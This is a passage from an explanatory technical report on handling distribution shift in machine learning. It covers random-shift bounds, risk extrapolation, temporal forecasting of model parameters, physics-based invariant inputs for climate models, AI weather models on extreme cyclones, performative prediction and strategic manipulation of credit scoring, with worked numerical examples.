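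Suppose the developer has 1,000 patients from each of two hospitals, and the average of each input typically differs by 0.1 standard deviations between them. Then δ² is 0.1² − 1/1,000 − 1/1,000 = 0.008. If the program's error is 20% in the first hospital, its loss has a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of this estimate for the second hospital is √(1/1,000 + 0.008) × 0.4, or 3.8 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 13% to 27%. Sampling error alone would give a range of 17.5% to 22.5%.

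### Where the random-shift model fails

The model suits differences that result from many small, unrelated influences much better than those that result from one decision changing one mechanism. In the hospital example, the share of patients with a test order rose from 26% to 63%, or 0.84 standard deviations. If the developer also records 19 inputs that stayed the same, the typical shift over all 20 inputs is only 0.19 standard deviations. The model then gives a 95% range for the error of about 15 points on either side of 20%, but the error rose by 35 points, to 55%.

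Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler found only that the bound often holds. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) discuss its limits in a follow-up, *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, warning that treating all change as random may be too restrictive because some differences are systematic. For example, a hospital may specialise in older patients, or researchers may deliberately recruit different kinds of participants.

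They solve this by splitting the shift into a systematic change in some of the inputs and a random change in everything else. They correct the systematic part by reweighting and treat the random part as extra uncertainty. To find the systematic part, they look for inputs that moved further than the random part can explain. With 20 inputs, their statistical test flags any input that moved more than about 3 times as far as expected. The test order in the example moved about 4.5 times as far, so the statistical test would flag it.

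Reweighting on the right input can still give the wrong error estimate. It assumes that patients with a test order still have a 31% chance of disease, so it predicts an error of 45% under the new policy, when the actual error is 55%. This estimate is much closer than the earlier one, but the remaining 10 points come from a systematic change in P(Y|X), which the split does not allow for.

Jin and Rothenhäusler tested their methods on three datasets. The first was the Pipeline project, in which 25 laboratories repeated tests of 10 hypotheses. The organisers had invited laboratories where they expected the original findings to replicate, so large systematic differences were unlikely. Compared with a standard covariate-shift adjustment, the new methods reduced the typical error by up to 40% for one hypothesis, and their intervals were reliable. They also worked well on the second dataset, whose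 organisers had deliberately chosen dissimilar groups of participants. Even the version that treated the whole shift as random did nearly as well on that dataset.

The third dataset was census data on income in US states. The new methods were again more accurate than the standard ones, but their 95% intervals contained the true figure too rarely for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that outcomes may have shifted more than would be expected from the inputs. This agrees with the earlier finding that conditional shifts cause most of the lost accuracy between states, and it makes the bound least dependable for the kind of tabular data on which developers would most like to use it.

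Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, used a different check of the model: whether the standardised differences between pairs of settings followed a bell curve. Differences in sales between ten shops fitted well. Differences in Medicare payments in California and the Midwest fitted partly, but some were too extreme for the model.

Their third dataset, a US health survey with measurements of lead in the blood, is the most relevant to planning ahead because it compares different years. There was little detectable shift between 2001 and 2005, but the differences between 1999 and 2015 or 2017 clearly did not follow the bell curve. Zhang and Rothenhäusler suggest a mixture of random changes and some other mechanism. That mechanism could be a trend, since lead exposure in the United States has been falling for decades. *Optimal Empirical Risk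 Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the model to random changes that are correlated from one period to the next, but acknowledges that the underlying assumption is strong.

### Shifts that go further than past ones

A developer may expect the next change to resemble past changes but to be larger. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, turned this expectation into a training method. Risk extrapolation extends Group DRO by also allowing negative weights on past environments, down to a limit λ. With *m* environments,

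worst-case risk = (1 − mλ) × highest risk + λ × sum of all the risks.

In the hospital example, the two policies give errors of 20% and 55%. With λ = −0.5, the worst-case risk is 2 × 55% − 0.5 × 75% = 72.5%. This is the error after a change 1.5 times as large as the one already seen, which would mean testing 95% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones. With λ = −1, the change is twice as large, doctors test everybody and the error is 90%. Any lower value of λ would require a negative number of untested patients. Krueger and colleagues accept such impossible distributions as part of the method, but a developer who wants a believable worst case should convert it back into ordinary rates to check that they are possible.

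They found that a simpler version worked better. It minimises

sum of the risks + β × variance of the risks,

where a larger β puts more emphasis on making the risks equal. For the ten hospitals, with errors in percentage points, it prefers program B once β exceeds about 0.3. The method can deliberately make a program worse in its best environments if that makes its performance more consistent.

On the coloured digits, this version scored 68.7%, against 17.1% for ordinary training and 22.3% for Group DRO. Group DRO failed because colour helped predict the label in both training environments, and therefore in every mixture of them. But these results used settings that earlier work had tuned on the test environment. When Krueger and colleagues chose the settings from the training environments alone, the method scored 52.1% and ordinary training 52.0%. On three collections of photographs and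 drawings, the two were also within a point of each other.

The method also has a weakness when some environments are inherently harder. Suppose one hospital records diagnoses so carelessly that no program can get below a 15% error there. The method cannot distinguish this unavoidable error from error caused by learning the wrong relation, and may equalise the risks by making predictions worse at the other hospitals. Krueger and colleagues report poor results in simulations where the amount of noise differed between environments. Quantile risk minimisation with a very high α has the same weakness, because it also pushes the risks towards equality.

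Extrapolation is most reasonable when the developer knows why the change might continue. If the hospital widened testing because tests became cheaper, and the price is still falling, a further change in the same direction is plausible. But if two hospitals differ because one treats children, that is no reason to expect a third that differs twice as much.

### Predicting the size of the set

The methods so far use one robustness set for all conditions, but the likely size of a shift can vary between them. Hospital admissions, for example, are harder to predict during an epidemic. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a model to predict the set's centre and radius from current conditions.

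Guo tested this on a daily choice of investments in 20 large US companies. Each day, a neural network uses recent prices to produce seven scenarios for the next day's returns, and a second model predicts a radius ρ. The system then chooses the share w of the money to put in each company by maximising

predicted return − ρ × √(sum of the squared shares) − penalties for risk and trading.

The square root is 1 if all the money is in one company and 0.22 if it is spread equally across 20 companies, so a larger radius leads to a more even spread. The radius model is trained to output a radius that exceeds the forecast error 90% of the time, with a small penalty for large radii.

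The test used the last 515 days of data, after the periods used for training and for choosing the settings:

| Method | Yearly return | Worst month | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a robustness set | −25.2% | −17.4% | – |
| Same forecasts, fixed radius | 27.5% | −7.1% | 35.4 |
| Same forecasts, predicted radius | 26.3% | −7.0% | 24.3 |

Using a robustness set made a very large difference, but predicting its radius added very little. Guo counts the smaller average radius as an advantage because it means less caution, but less caution helps only if it leads to better decisions, and the return was slightly lower. The predicted radius also hardly varied, averaging 22.4 in the periods when it was lowest and 26.6 when it was highest, so a fixed radius of about 24 might have done equally well.

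The forecast errors stayed within the predicted radius on only 76% of the test days, not 90%. Guo attributes this to settings that favoured returns over coverage, and recommends a separate correction where strict risk control is necessary. The experiment also covers only one group of companies and one split of the data. Predicting the set is sensible, but this is weak evidence that it improves on a well-chosen fixed set.

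### Checking whether the past is a fair sample

All of these estimates depend on how past environments relate to future ones. They are safest when the developer controls how the past environments are selected. Eastwood and colleagues propose choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and then releasing the program to all US hospitals. The program should then meet its target in a share of hospitals close to α. Random selection justifies this expectation for the hospitals as they are at the time, but not as they will be five years later.

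Past shifts are a poorer guide to future ones if the developer used whichever hospitals volunteered, since these may have better records or more staff. They are also a poorer guide if one cause, such as a national guideline, can affect many hospitals at once. Hospitals share funders and suppliers, as Eastwood and colleagues note, so more than ten hospitals in 100 could have problems even with an α of 0.9.

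A developer can partly test the assumption by holding out the latest environments. With yearly records from many hospitals, this could work as follows:

1. Set aside the most recent year and do not use it for training or for choosing settings.
2. Use the earlier years to train the program and to estimate the risk that it should stay below in 90% of environments.
3. Count how many of the held-out environments exceed that level.
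4. Repeat the test with environments held out at random from all years.

If the estimate is right, about one in ten held-out environments should exceed the level. Four or more out of ten would do so only 1.3% of the time, so that would be good evidence against the estimate. If the program passes when random environments are held out but fails when the latest ones are, something has probably changed over time. If it fails both ways, it's more likely that there are too few environments or that the fitted curve is wrong.

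Passing is weaker evidence. If the true share of environments above the level were 30% instead of 10%, four or more out of ten would exceed it only 35% of the time, so the test would usually miss the problem. Repeating the test on several past years helps, provided each test uses only data from before the year being tested. The years also need to include some real changes, because a hospital that kept the same testing policy would pass every year until it adopted a new one.

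## Forecasting shifts that follow a trend or a known law

Some distribution shifts are regular enough to predict. Flu returns every winter, and sensors drift as they age. If developers can work out the pattern, they can prepare a program for one particular distribution instead of guarding against the many possible ones in a robustness set. They can work it out from past records or from scientific knowledge of the cause. Past records alone have mostly led to modest improvements on real data, while scientific knowledge has led to some very large improvements, mainly in simulations.

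### A program that ignores the calendar

Suppose a clinic sees general patients in odd weeks and runs a specialist session in even weeks. In odd weeks 20% of the patients have a certain disease, and in even weeks 80% do. A program has to label each patient "sick" or "healthy" with no information except, perhaps, the date.

| Program's answer | Error in odd weeks | Error in even weeks | Average error |
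|---|---|---|---|
| Always "healthy" | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Always "sick" | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Whatever was more common last week | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| "Healthy" in odd weeks, "sick" in even weeks | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Ordinary training pools all the weeks, and half of the patients in them are sick, so its error can't fall below 50% however many records it has. Updating the program every week is even worse, because each update fits the week that just ended. This no-change forecast is wrong four times out of five here.

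The example is adapted from *Prospective Learning* by De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), who study how a program can learn when the best answer changes over time. A prospective learner uses past data to choose a sequence of programs, one for each future moment, with the goal of minimizing the average loss over the entire future. In practice this can be a single neural network that takes time as an extra input. De Silva and colleagues encode time as sine and cosine waves of different lengths so that the network can detect a cycle.

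They tested this on handwritten digits and small photographs. The correct label for an image depended on which of four tasks was active, and the active task changed every 10 steps in a fixed cycle. The network that received the time as an input approached the lowest achievable error. Three methods that did not use the time did far worse, including two that kept updating as new data arrived.

### What the theory assumes

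De Silva and colleagues also proved that a learner that picks the sequence with the lowest past loss will eventually do about as well as possible. The proof requires three things:

- The process that generates the data is one of a finite number of possible processes.
- As data accumulate, the learner considers more and more sequences, and these eventually include one about as good as the best possible.
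- For every sequence under consideration, the loss on past data gets close to the average loss over the long-run future.

The last condition is the most demanding in practice. Suppose the clinic alternates for 199 weeks and then cancels the specialist session for good. The alternating program's error was 20% until then, but it averages 50% from week 200 onwards. The records from the first 199 weeks look the same as those of a clinic that keeps alternating. The theorem guarantees success only after enough data, and that guarantee doesn't cover week 200.

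Even a process with fixed rules may be predictable only a short way ahead. In another example from De Silva and colleagues, each outcome is either 0 or 1 and has a 90% chance of differing from the previous one. The best forecast is wrong 10% of the time one step ahead, 34% of the time five steps ahead and 45% of the time ten steps ahead. Averaged over an endless future, no forecast beats a coin toss. De Silva and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the near future in such cases. A developer could instead decide how long to use each forecast before making a new one.

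In choosing how to encode time, the developer also makes an assumption about how the data will shift. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) compared the wave encoding with one made of powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on). The waves worked best when two tasks alternated, and the powers worked best when the task drifted steadily in one direction. On the alternating tasks, the network with powers of time performed poorly, although it had the same dates and data. The developer therefore has to know roughly whether to expect a cycle or a trend.

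### Extrapolating the model itself

Temporal domain generalisation is a family of methods for programs that must work in a later period without any data from it. Many of these methods look at how the best program has changed so far and continue that movement:

1. Divide the records into periods, such as years.
2. Fit a version of the program to each period.
3. Describe how the program's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) moved from one period to the next.
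4. Extend that path to the future period and use the parameters found there.

For example, suppose a program reports "sick" when a blood measurement is above a cut-off. The laboratory's machine drifts, so the best cut-offs over four years were 50, 52, 54 and 56. Extending this trend gives 58 for the fifth year. A program trained on all four years together would use about 53, and one trained on only the last year would use 56. If the drift continues, the extrapolated cut-off is right and the pooled one is 5 too low. But if the laboratory recalibrates the machine and the best cut-off returns to 50, the extrapolated cut-off has the largest error. It is 8 too high, compared with 6 for the last-year cut-off and 3 for the pooled one.

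A neural network can have millions of parameters, and their paths are noisy, so current methods simplify the problem in different ways.

FreKoo++, which Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *FreKoo++*, compresses the parameters from each period into a short list of numbers. It then describes the path of that list as a sum of components of the form

e^(σt) × (a cos ωt − b sin ωt).

Here ω sets how fast a component oscillates, and σ sets whether it grows or fades. A component with ω = 0 is a plain trend. The method extends the slow, lasting components into the future and holds the fast or fading ones at their latest values, assuming these are mostly noise. Yu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the extra loss from a forecast. Part of the bound depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. That part grows in proportion to the distance if no component grows over time, but can grow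 exponentially if one does. Training therefore penalises growing components.

*Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a more cautious method. It first trains one network on all periods, then makes a slightly adjusted copy for each period. It finds the few main directions in which the copies differ and uses a standard time-series method to predict where the next period will lie along them. The final network is an average of the copies, weighted towards those closest to the predicted position, so it can't move beyond their range.

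In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), Helli, Schnurr and colleagues generated about 30 million artificial datasets from random causal graphs in which some of the causal links became stronger or weaker over time. They trained a network to predict later records in each dataset from earlier ones. Given a new table of dated records, the network makes its predictions directly rather than extrapolating parameters, using what it learned about how such changes tend to continue.

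The table compares each method with ordinary training, except the last, which it compares with the strongest ordinary method. AUC is the probability that a program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Data | Ordinary | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreKoo++ | Two rotating crescents of points (artificial) | 13.5% error | 1.3% error |
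| | School yearbook portraits | 8.6% error | 5.4% error |
| | Popularity of news articles | 33.8% error | 31.1% error |
| Temporal Experts Averaging | Average of seven image and text datasets | 72.7% accuracy | 75.8% accuracy |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Eight artificial datasets | AUC 0.749 | AUC 0.844 |
| | Ten real datasets | AUC 0.820 | AUC 0.822 |

### How much of the gain comes from forecasting

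The gains are largest on artificial data, where researchers built in a regular change. Helli and colleagues improved AUC on real data by less than the uncertainty in their measurements, but their method raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.6% and gave more reliable probabilities. They suggest that real shifts are more complex and therefore much harder to extrapolate.

Earlier tests were more discouraging. Helli and colleagues report that Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark of five datasets with real changes over time, compared 13 methods and found that none consistently beat ordinary training. They also cite studies of clinical records in which estimates of hospital mortality and cardiovascular risk became less accurate over the years, and in which intensive-care models failed to adapt to patients with COVID-19. Those studies are good evidence that clinical models get worse over time, but they don't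 show that anyone could have predicted how.

Newer results are better, but checks by Liu and colleagues show that part of the improvement has little to do with forecasting. Using only the copy adjusted to the most recent period gave an average accuracy of 74.1%, which accounts for nearly half of the total gain. A standard method that averages networks without using dates also reached about 74.1%. This figure is the average of the individual dataset results; the paper reports 74.8%, which does not match them.

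They also shuffled the order of the training periods on two datasets, so that there was no trend to extend. On the yearbook portraits, the method improved on ordinary training by 7.5 points with the correct order and 7.0 points with the shuffled one. On satellite images, the gains were 2.7 and 1.1 points. So the order mattered for the satellite images but accounted for almost none of the improvement on the portraits.

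The results also depend heavily on the dataset. Yu and colleagues tested nine earlier methods for handling change over time. On the news articles, seven of them made more errors than ordinary training, though some made only slightly more. On a dataset of electricity prices, FreKoo++ reduced the error from 23.0% to 10.1%. Electricity use has strong daily and yearly cycles, which may explain why forecasting helped much more there.

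A developer who wants to use a method that forecasts shifts should check that it beats both ordinary training on all past data and a program that relies on the latest period. The method should also do worse when the periods are shuffled. If it passes only the comparison with ordinary training, the developer can probably get the same benefit from more recent data or from averaging, with less risk when a trend breaks.

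### Using physics to make a warmer world look familiar

In some fields, such as climate modelling, the direction of a shift is known independently of past records. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells about 100 kilometres wide, which are too large to represent individual clouds, so researchers train neural networks to estimate how clouds and other small processes heat and moisten each cell. These networks have to work in a warmer climate than any on record.

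Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, trained networks on a simulated climate 4°C colder than a reference climate similar to today's, and tested them on one 4°C warmer than the reference. An ordinary network failed badly in the warm climate because the temperatures and humidities there were outside its training range. The researchers then used physics to replace three inputs with versions whose distributions hardly change as the world warms:

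- Relative humidity replaced the amount of water vapour in the air.
- The buoyancy of a rising plume of air replaced temperature.
- A measure that depends mainly on wind near the surface replaced the heat carried upwards by evaporation.

For example, air at 25°C can hold about 20 grams of water vapour per kilogram, and air at 33°C about 32 grams. Half-saturated air therefore contains about 10 grams at 25°C and 16 at 33°C. Training data from cool air may include few examples with 16 grams, but it includes many with a relative humidity of 50%. Changing the network's input from grams of water vapour per kilogram to relative humidity by itself reduced the error in the warm tropics by a factor of 5 to 10.

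The table gives the average squared error of programs trained on the cold climate of a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. The last column is for a planet with continents and the same cold climate.

| Program | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
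| Neural network, physical inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| The same, with training that limits overfitting | 198 | 483 | 224 |

A network trained on the warm climate had an error of 362, so the physical inputs removed most of the error caused by the shift, without reducing accuracy in the cold climate. These networks kept the information but received it in a different form, unlike the invariant program in the hospital example, which ignored test orders. Beucler and colleagues didn't have to predict how much the world would warm, because the same inputs work over a range of temperatures.

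The physical inputs helped the network handle warming, but not every shift. In the simulation with continents, the network with physical inputs did worse than linear regression until the researchers added methods to limit overfitting. When they trained it on the planet with continents and tested it on the ocean planet, the physical inputs raised the error from 247 to 312. One reason may be that evaporation over land does not follow the same law as evaporation over the sea.

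The evidence has two other limits. Beucler and colleagues chose the replacements partly by how well they carried over from the cold climate to the reference climate, so they had some data from a warmer climate, though not the warmest. They also tested individual predictions rather than networks running inside a climate model, where small errors could build up.

### Forecasting storms stronger than any in the data

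A related question is whether a weather model can learn physics from data alone and apply it to more extreme conditions. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this with FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from past weather. They removed all data containing tropical cyclones of about Category 3 or above from its training set, then had it forecast 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest category. As controls, they trained other versions on either the full data or a set with the same amount of data removed at random.

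The air pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm gets stronger. In forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all runs of the two control versions went below 970 hectopascals, the threshold for Category 5 in these data. The version trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 and forecast a moderate storm, with no sign in its output of the error. When the researchers started it from a cyclone that was already strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken towards the strengths in its training data.

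This version forecast ordinary weather around the world as well as the others did, so a developer who looked only at average scores would have missed the problem. Its training data also included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

The results were much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean. A model trained without strong western Pacific cyclones could use what it had learned from the Atlantic, and it did about as well on 3 of 13 Pacific storms as the model trained on the full dataset. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), the researchers reached the same conclusion about the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024. A model can therefore forecast an event that is new to a region, provided that its training data included the same mechanism at similar strength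 somewhere else.

More recent studies show that AI models can forecast many extremes well. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that AI models that produce a range of possible outcomes forecast extreme heat, including record-breaking heat, clearly better than a leading physics-based system in every region they examined. They argue that earlier studies made AI look worse by comparing single forecasts. These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment, because a record for one place can be within the range of a model's training data from other places.

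Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the best AI model predicted the location of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based system did, but tended to underestimate the strongest winds. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are common in the data, while its peak strength depends on conditions that are rare.

Researchers are also trying to fill the gap in the data with generated storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would turn it into a much more dangerous storm. In their weather model, the altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They suggest using such storms as training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event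 tail of short rainfall records* (2026), a generator called StormGen produced rainstorms well beyond the range that researchers had left in its training data. This suggests that learned models can sometimes go beyond their data. It does not contradict Sun and colleagues, because producing a plausible extreme storm is a different task from forecasting when a real one will strengthen.

### Telling a trend from a break

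Before relying on a forecast, a developer can look for signs that the change will continue:

| Question | Signs of a forecastable shift | Signs of a break |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the change? | Something that will continue, such as warming, wear or the calendar | A decision or an event, such as a new guideline or machine |
| How much of the pattern is on record? | Several full cycles, or many steps in the same direction | A single change, or part of one cycle |
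| How did earlier forecasts do? | They beat the no-change forecast on several past dates | They were no better, or did equally well with the periods shuffled |
| What do recent errors look like? | They fall on both sides of the forecast | They are suddenly much larger, or all on one side |
| Has the program seen this mechanism at this strength? | Yes, at least in another place | No, and it has no physical law to connect the new conditions to old ones |

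The cause of a trend is usually the best guide to whether it will continue, because even a smooth trend can end at any time. The share of patients with a test order might rise by one percentage point a year for a decade, then jump when the hospital changes its policy. Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, explain that the usual guarantees for time series require the influence of past events to fade over time. If there is an abrupt structural change, the guarantee has to allow for it explicitly, so someone has to know about the change or assume its size.

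Forecast errors can reveal an unannounced break. If a forecast is sound and its errors are independent, each error is about equally likely to be too high or too low, so six in a row on the same side would happen only about 3% of the time. Collecting six errors takes six years with yearly data, so developers should use monthly or weekly errors where they can. However, errors close together in time are often related, which makes a run of them weaker evidence of a break. A single error far larger than any before it is a quicker warning.

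Developers can sometimes predict a break in the records from outside information. If a hospital announces that wider testing will begin in March, the developer can ask what rates to expect and forecast a step change in that month. If the developer knows that a new policy is likely but not when it will start or how far it will go, it is safer to use a robustness set that includes both the old and the new policy than to extend the trend.

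## Allowing for changes that the system itself causes

Some distribution shifts, such as the return of flu every winter, happen whether or not anyone uses an AI system, but others happen because someone released one. Doctors may order fewer tests if they learn that every order triggers an alarm, and loan applicants may change their habits once they know which ones a bank's system scores highly. A developer cannot forecast these shifts from old records alone, because they depend on which system the developer releases.

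### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proposed what is now the standard description of this problem. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution that results from releasing that model. The developer wants a low performative risk:

performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ under D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, changing the model alters both the predictions and the cases it has to predict.

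Suppose a shop's program predicts a product's daily sales, and the staff give the product more shelf space when the prediction is higher. If the program predicts θ units, average daily sales are 10 + 0.5θ. The first prediction is 0, and each month the shop retrains the program to predict the previous month's average. The table also shows what happens if the coefficient on θ is 1.2 or −0.5 instead of 0.5.

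| Retraining | 10 + 0.5θ | 10 + 1.2θ | 10 − 0.5θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| Third | 17.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| Fourth | 18.8 | 53.7 | 6.3 |
| Eventually | 20 | runs away | 6.7 |

With an effect of 0.5, the predictions approach 20, because a prediction of 20 leads to sales of exactly 20. A forecast that ignored the feedback would stay at 10, while sales would be 15. A shop that knew the formula could predict 20 from the start, without retraining.

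A model is stable if, under the distribution it produces, no other model has a lower risk. Retraining on that distribution would therefore return the same model. The best model, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal, has the lowest performative risk, meaning a model's risk under the distribution it produces. In the shop example, 20 is both stable and best, but the stable and best models can differ.

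For example, suppose a bank divides applicants into a riskier and a safer group. If it predicted a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default. Raising a prediction by one percentage point also raises the interest rate, which raises the true default rate by 0.2 points. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the true rates. The best model, in the sense of having the lowest average squared error, predicts 83% and 17%, although the true rates are then 77% and 23%. Its error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because defaults are easier to predict when their rates are closer to 0% or 100%. A bank that minimised this error would push some customers into default, unless it also counted that harm as a loss. (This is a version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example with numbers added.)

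### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

ε is the most the distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, when the parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of a single predicted number, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. In the shop example, an effect of 0.5 halves the distance with each retraining, from 20 to 10 to 5.

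Some problems have no stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who all take the road an app predicts will be fastest, which makes it congested. An app retrained on that evening's traffic could send everyone down the other road next time, and keep switching between the two each time it is retrained.

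*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a learning method converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This holds however the data distribution D(θ) depends on the deployed model θ. When no single model is stable, the method converges to a stable mixture of models, from which the developer draws one at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to reach stability with few releases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions for convergence when some outcomes are missing, as when a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

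These results do not guarantee low error. Suppose the shop's program can only predict numbers from 0 to 100, and the effect is 1.2. Retraining ends at 100, which is stable because no higher prediction is possible, but sales are then 130, so the error is 30. A prediction of 0 would be wrong by only 10. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can use the data a model produces to confirm that it is stable, but can only show that it is best by comparing it with every alternative, each under the distribution that alternative would produce.

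Feedback in the housing market seems to die out. The property website Zillow publishes an automatic estimate of each home's value, called the Zestimate, which can influence the prices that later estimates learn from. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) found that a sizable share, but not all, of a change carried through each stage of the selling process. If an extra dollar on the estimate added 80 cents to the asking price, each extra dollar of asking price added 70 cents to the sale price, and each extra dollar of sale price added 90 cents to later estimates, only about 50 cents of the original dollar would come back. In their simulation, disturbances soon died out. Real disturbances after the US declared a national emergency in March 2020 also faded within months, although a market can recover from such a shock for other reasons.

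### People who adapt on purpose

Strategic classification is the case in which people change their inputs to get a better decision. In the standard model, set out in *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), the decision-maker chooses a rule first. A person with true features x then chooses to present features x′ that maximise

benefit of the decision given x′ − cost of changing x to x′.

Applying this to everyone in the original data gives D(θ) for any rule, including rules that nobody has tried.

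Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a true credit score of at least 60. A loan is worth $200 to an applicant, and applicants can pay $20 to raise their score by one point without becoming more creditworthy. Anyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach 60 for no more than the loan is worth. If the bank requires 70 instead, only people with a true score of at least 60 will find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, so the bank lends to exactly the people it wanted. However, an honest applicant with a true score of 65 now has to spend $100 to qualify.

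Extrapolating a trend could not have produced this solution, because the scores show no trend before the bank announces its rule. Afterwards they jump, then stop rising once everyone who can reach the cut-off has done so. The incentive model predicts both the jump and where it ends.

Anticipating the changes a system will cause can also help its developer choose inputs. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) argues for inputs that cause the outcome, because people who change these can improve the outcome. For example, a loan applicant who pays off debts lowers the bank's risk, whereas phone habits stop predicting repayment once applicants adopt them just to get a better score.

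### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested whether a developer can measure these incentives and design for them. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install an app that recorded how they used their phones. Some Kenyan lenders collect similar data to set credit limits.

The experiment had three kinds of week. In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment. In "simple" weeks, the app paid them for changing one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. Their responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned either an ordinary rule or one designed to account for manipulation, and either disclosed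 the rule or kept it secret.

With quadratic costs, the predicted change in a behaviour is the payment per action divided by the behaviour's cost parameter. The ordinary income rule deducted 0.395 cents per text sent, and the cost parameter for texts was 0.035, so the predicted drop was about 11 texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, so the predicted drop was about 3. The developer could correct for a change that was the same for everyone, so the damage comes from differences between people. The most able tenth of participants found manipulation at least twice as easy as the least able tenth.

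The table shows the typical error in dollars across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess:

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, no manipulation | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted, rule disclosed | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Measured, rule secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Measured, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Once participants knew the rules, the robust rules had 11% less error than the ordinary ones, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The model predicted that switching from secret ordinary rules to disclosed robust ones would raise the error by 9.8%, and the measured increase was 9.3%.

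That close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measured figure has a standard error of 4.2 points and the model greatly overestimated the damage to the ordinary rules. Björkegren and colleagues also re-estimated the costs after the experiment and adjusted one setting to match the rules they had used, so the published predictions were not strictly made in advance. The comparison between the rules is stronger evidence, because the researchers had to commit to each rule before participants responded to it. Its main limit is that phone use predicted income and intelligence very weakly to begin with.

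The usual alternatives to anticipating manipulation are to drop inputs that are easy to manipulate or to keep retraining. In simulations in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), dropping inputs discarded useful information. Retraining nearly matched the robust rules after about four rounds, then got worse. In a more extreme simulation, chosen to show how standard methods can fail, manipulation raised an ordinary rule's squared error from 0.27 to 3,961. One retraining reduced it to 626 and a second to 8.4, while a rule that anticipated manipulation had an error of 1.9 from the start. That rule's error was 10.8 when it assumed double the true manipulation costs and ignored the links between behaviours. Anticipating manipulation matters most in the settings that *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) considers, such as when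 a government agency cannot keep changing a policy or cannot accept even one bad round.

### Where a model of incentives breaks

People can respond only to what they believe about a rule. When the Kenyan participants did not know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the opposite direction to what it rewarded. When they knew it, 75% went in the rewarded direction. A model that assumes everyone understands the rule would have been wrong about participants who did not know it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* similarly argues for modelling applicants more realistically instead of assuming they are perfectly rational.

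Costs can also change. If a new tool halves the cost of raising a credit score to $10 a point, people with a true score of 50 can reach the bank's cut-off of 70, and the bank again approves people it meant to reject. Sometimes the rule itself changes the cost, for example by creating a market for coaching. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies cases where today's rule affects the cost of manipulating tomorrow's. A developer would need to measure costs again after such a change.

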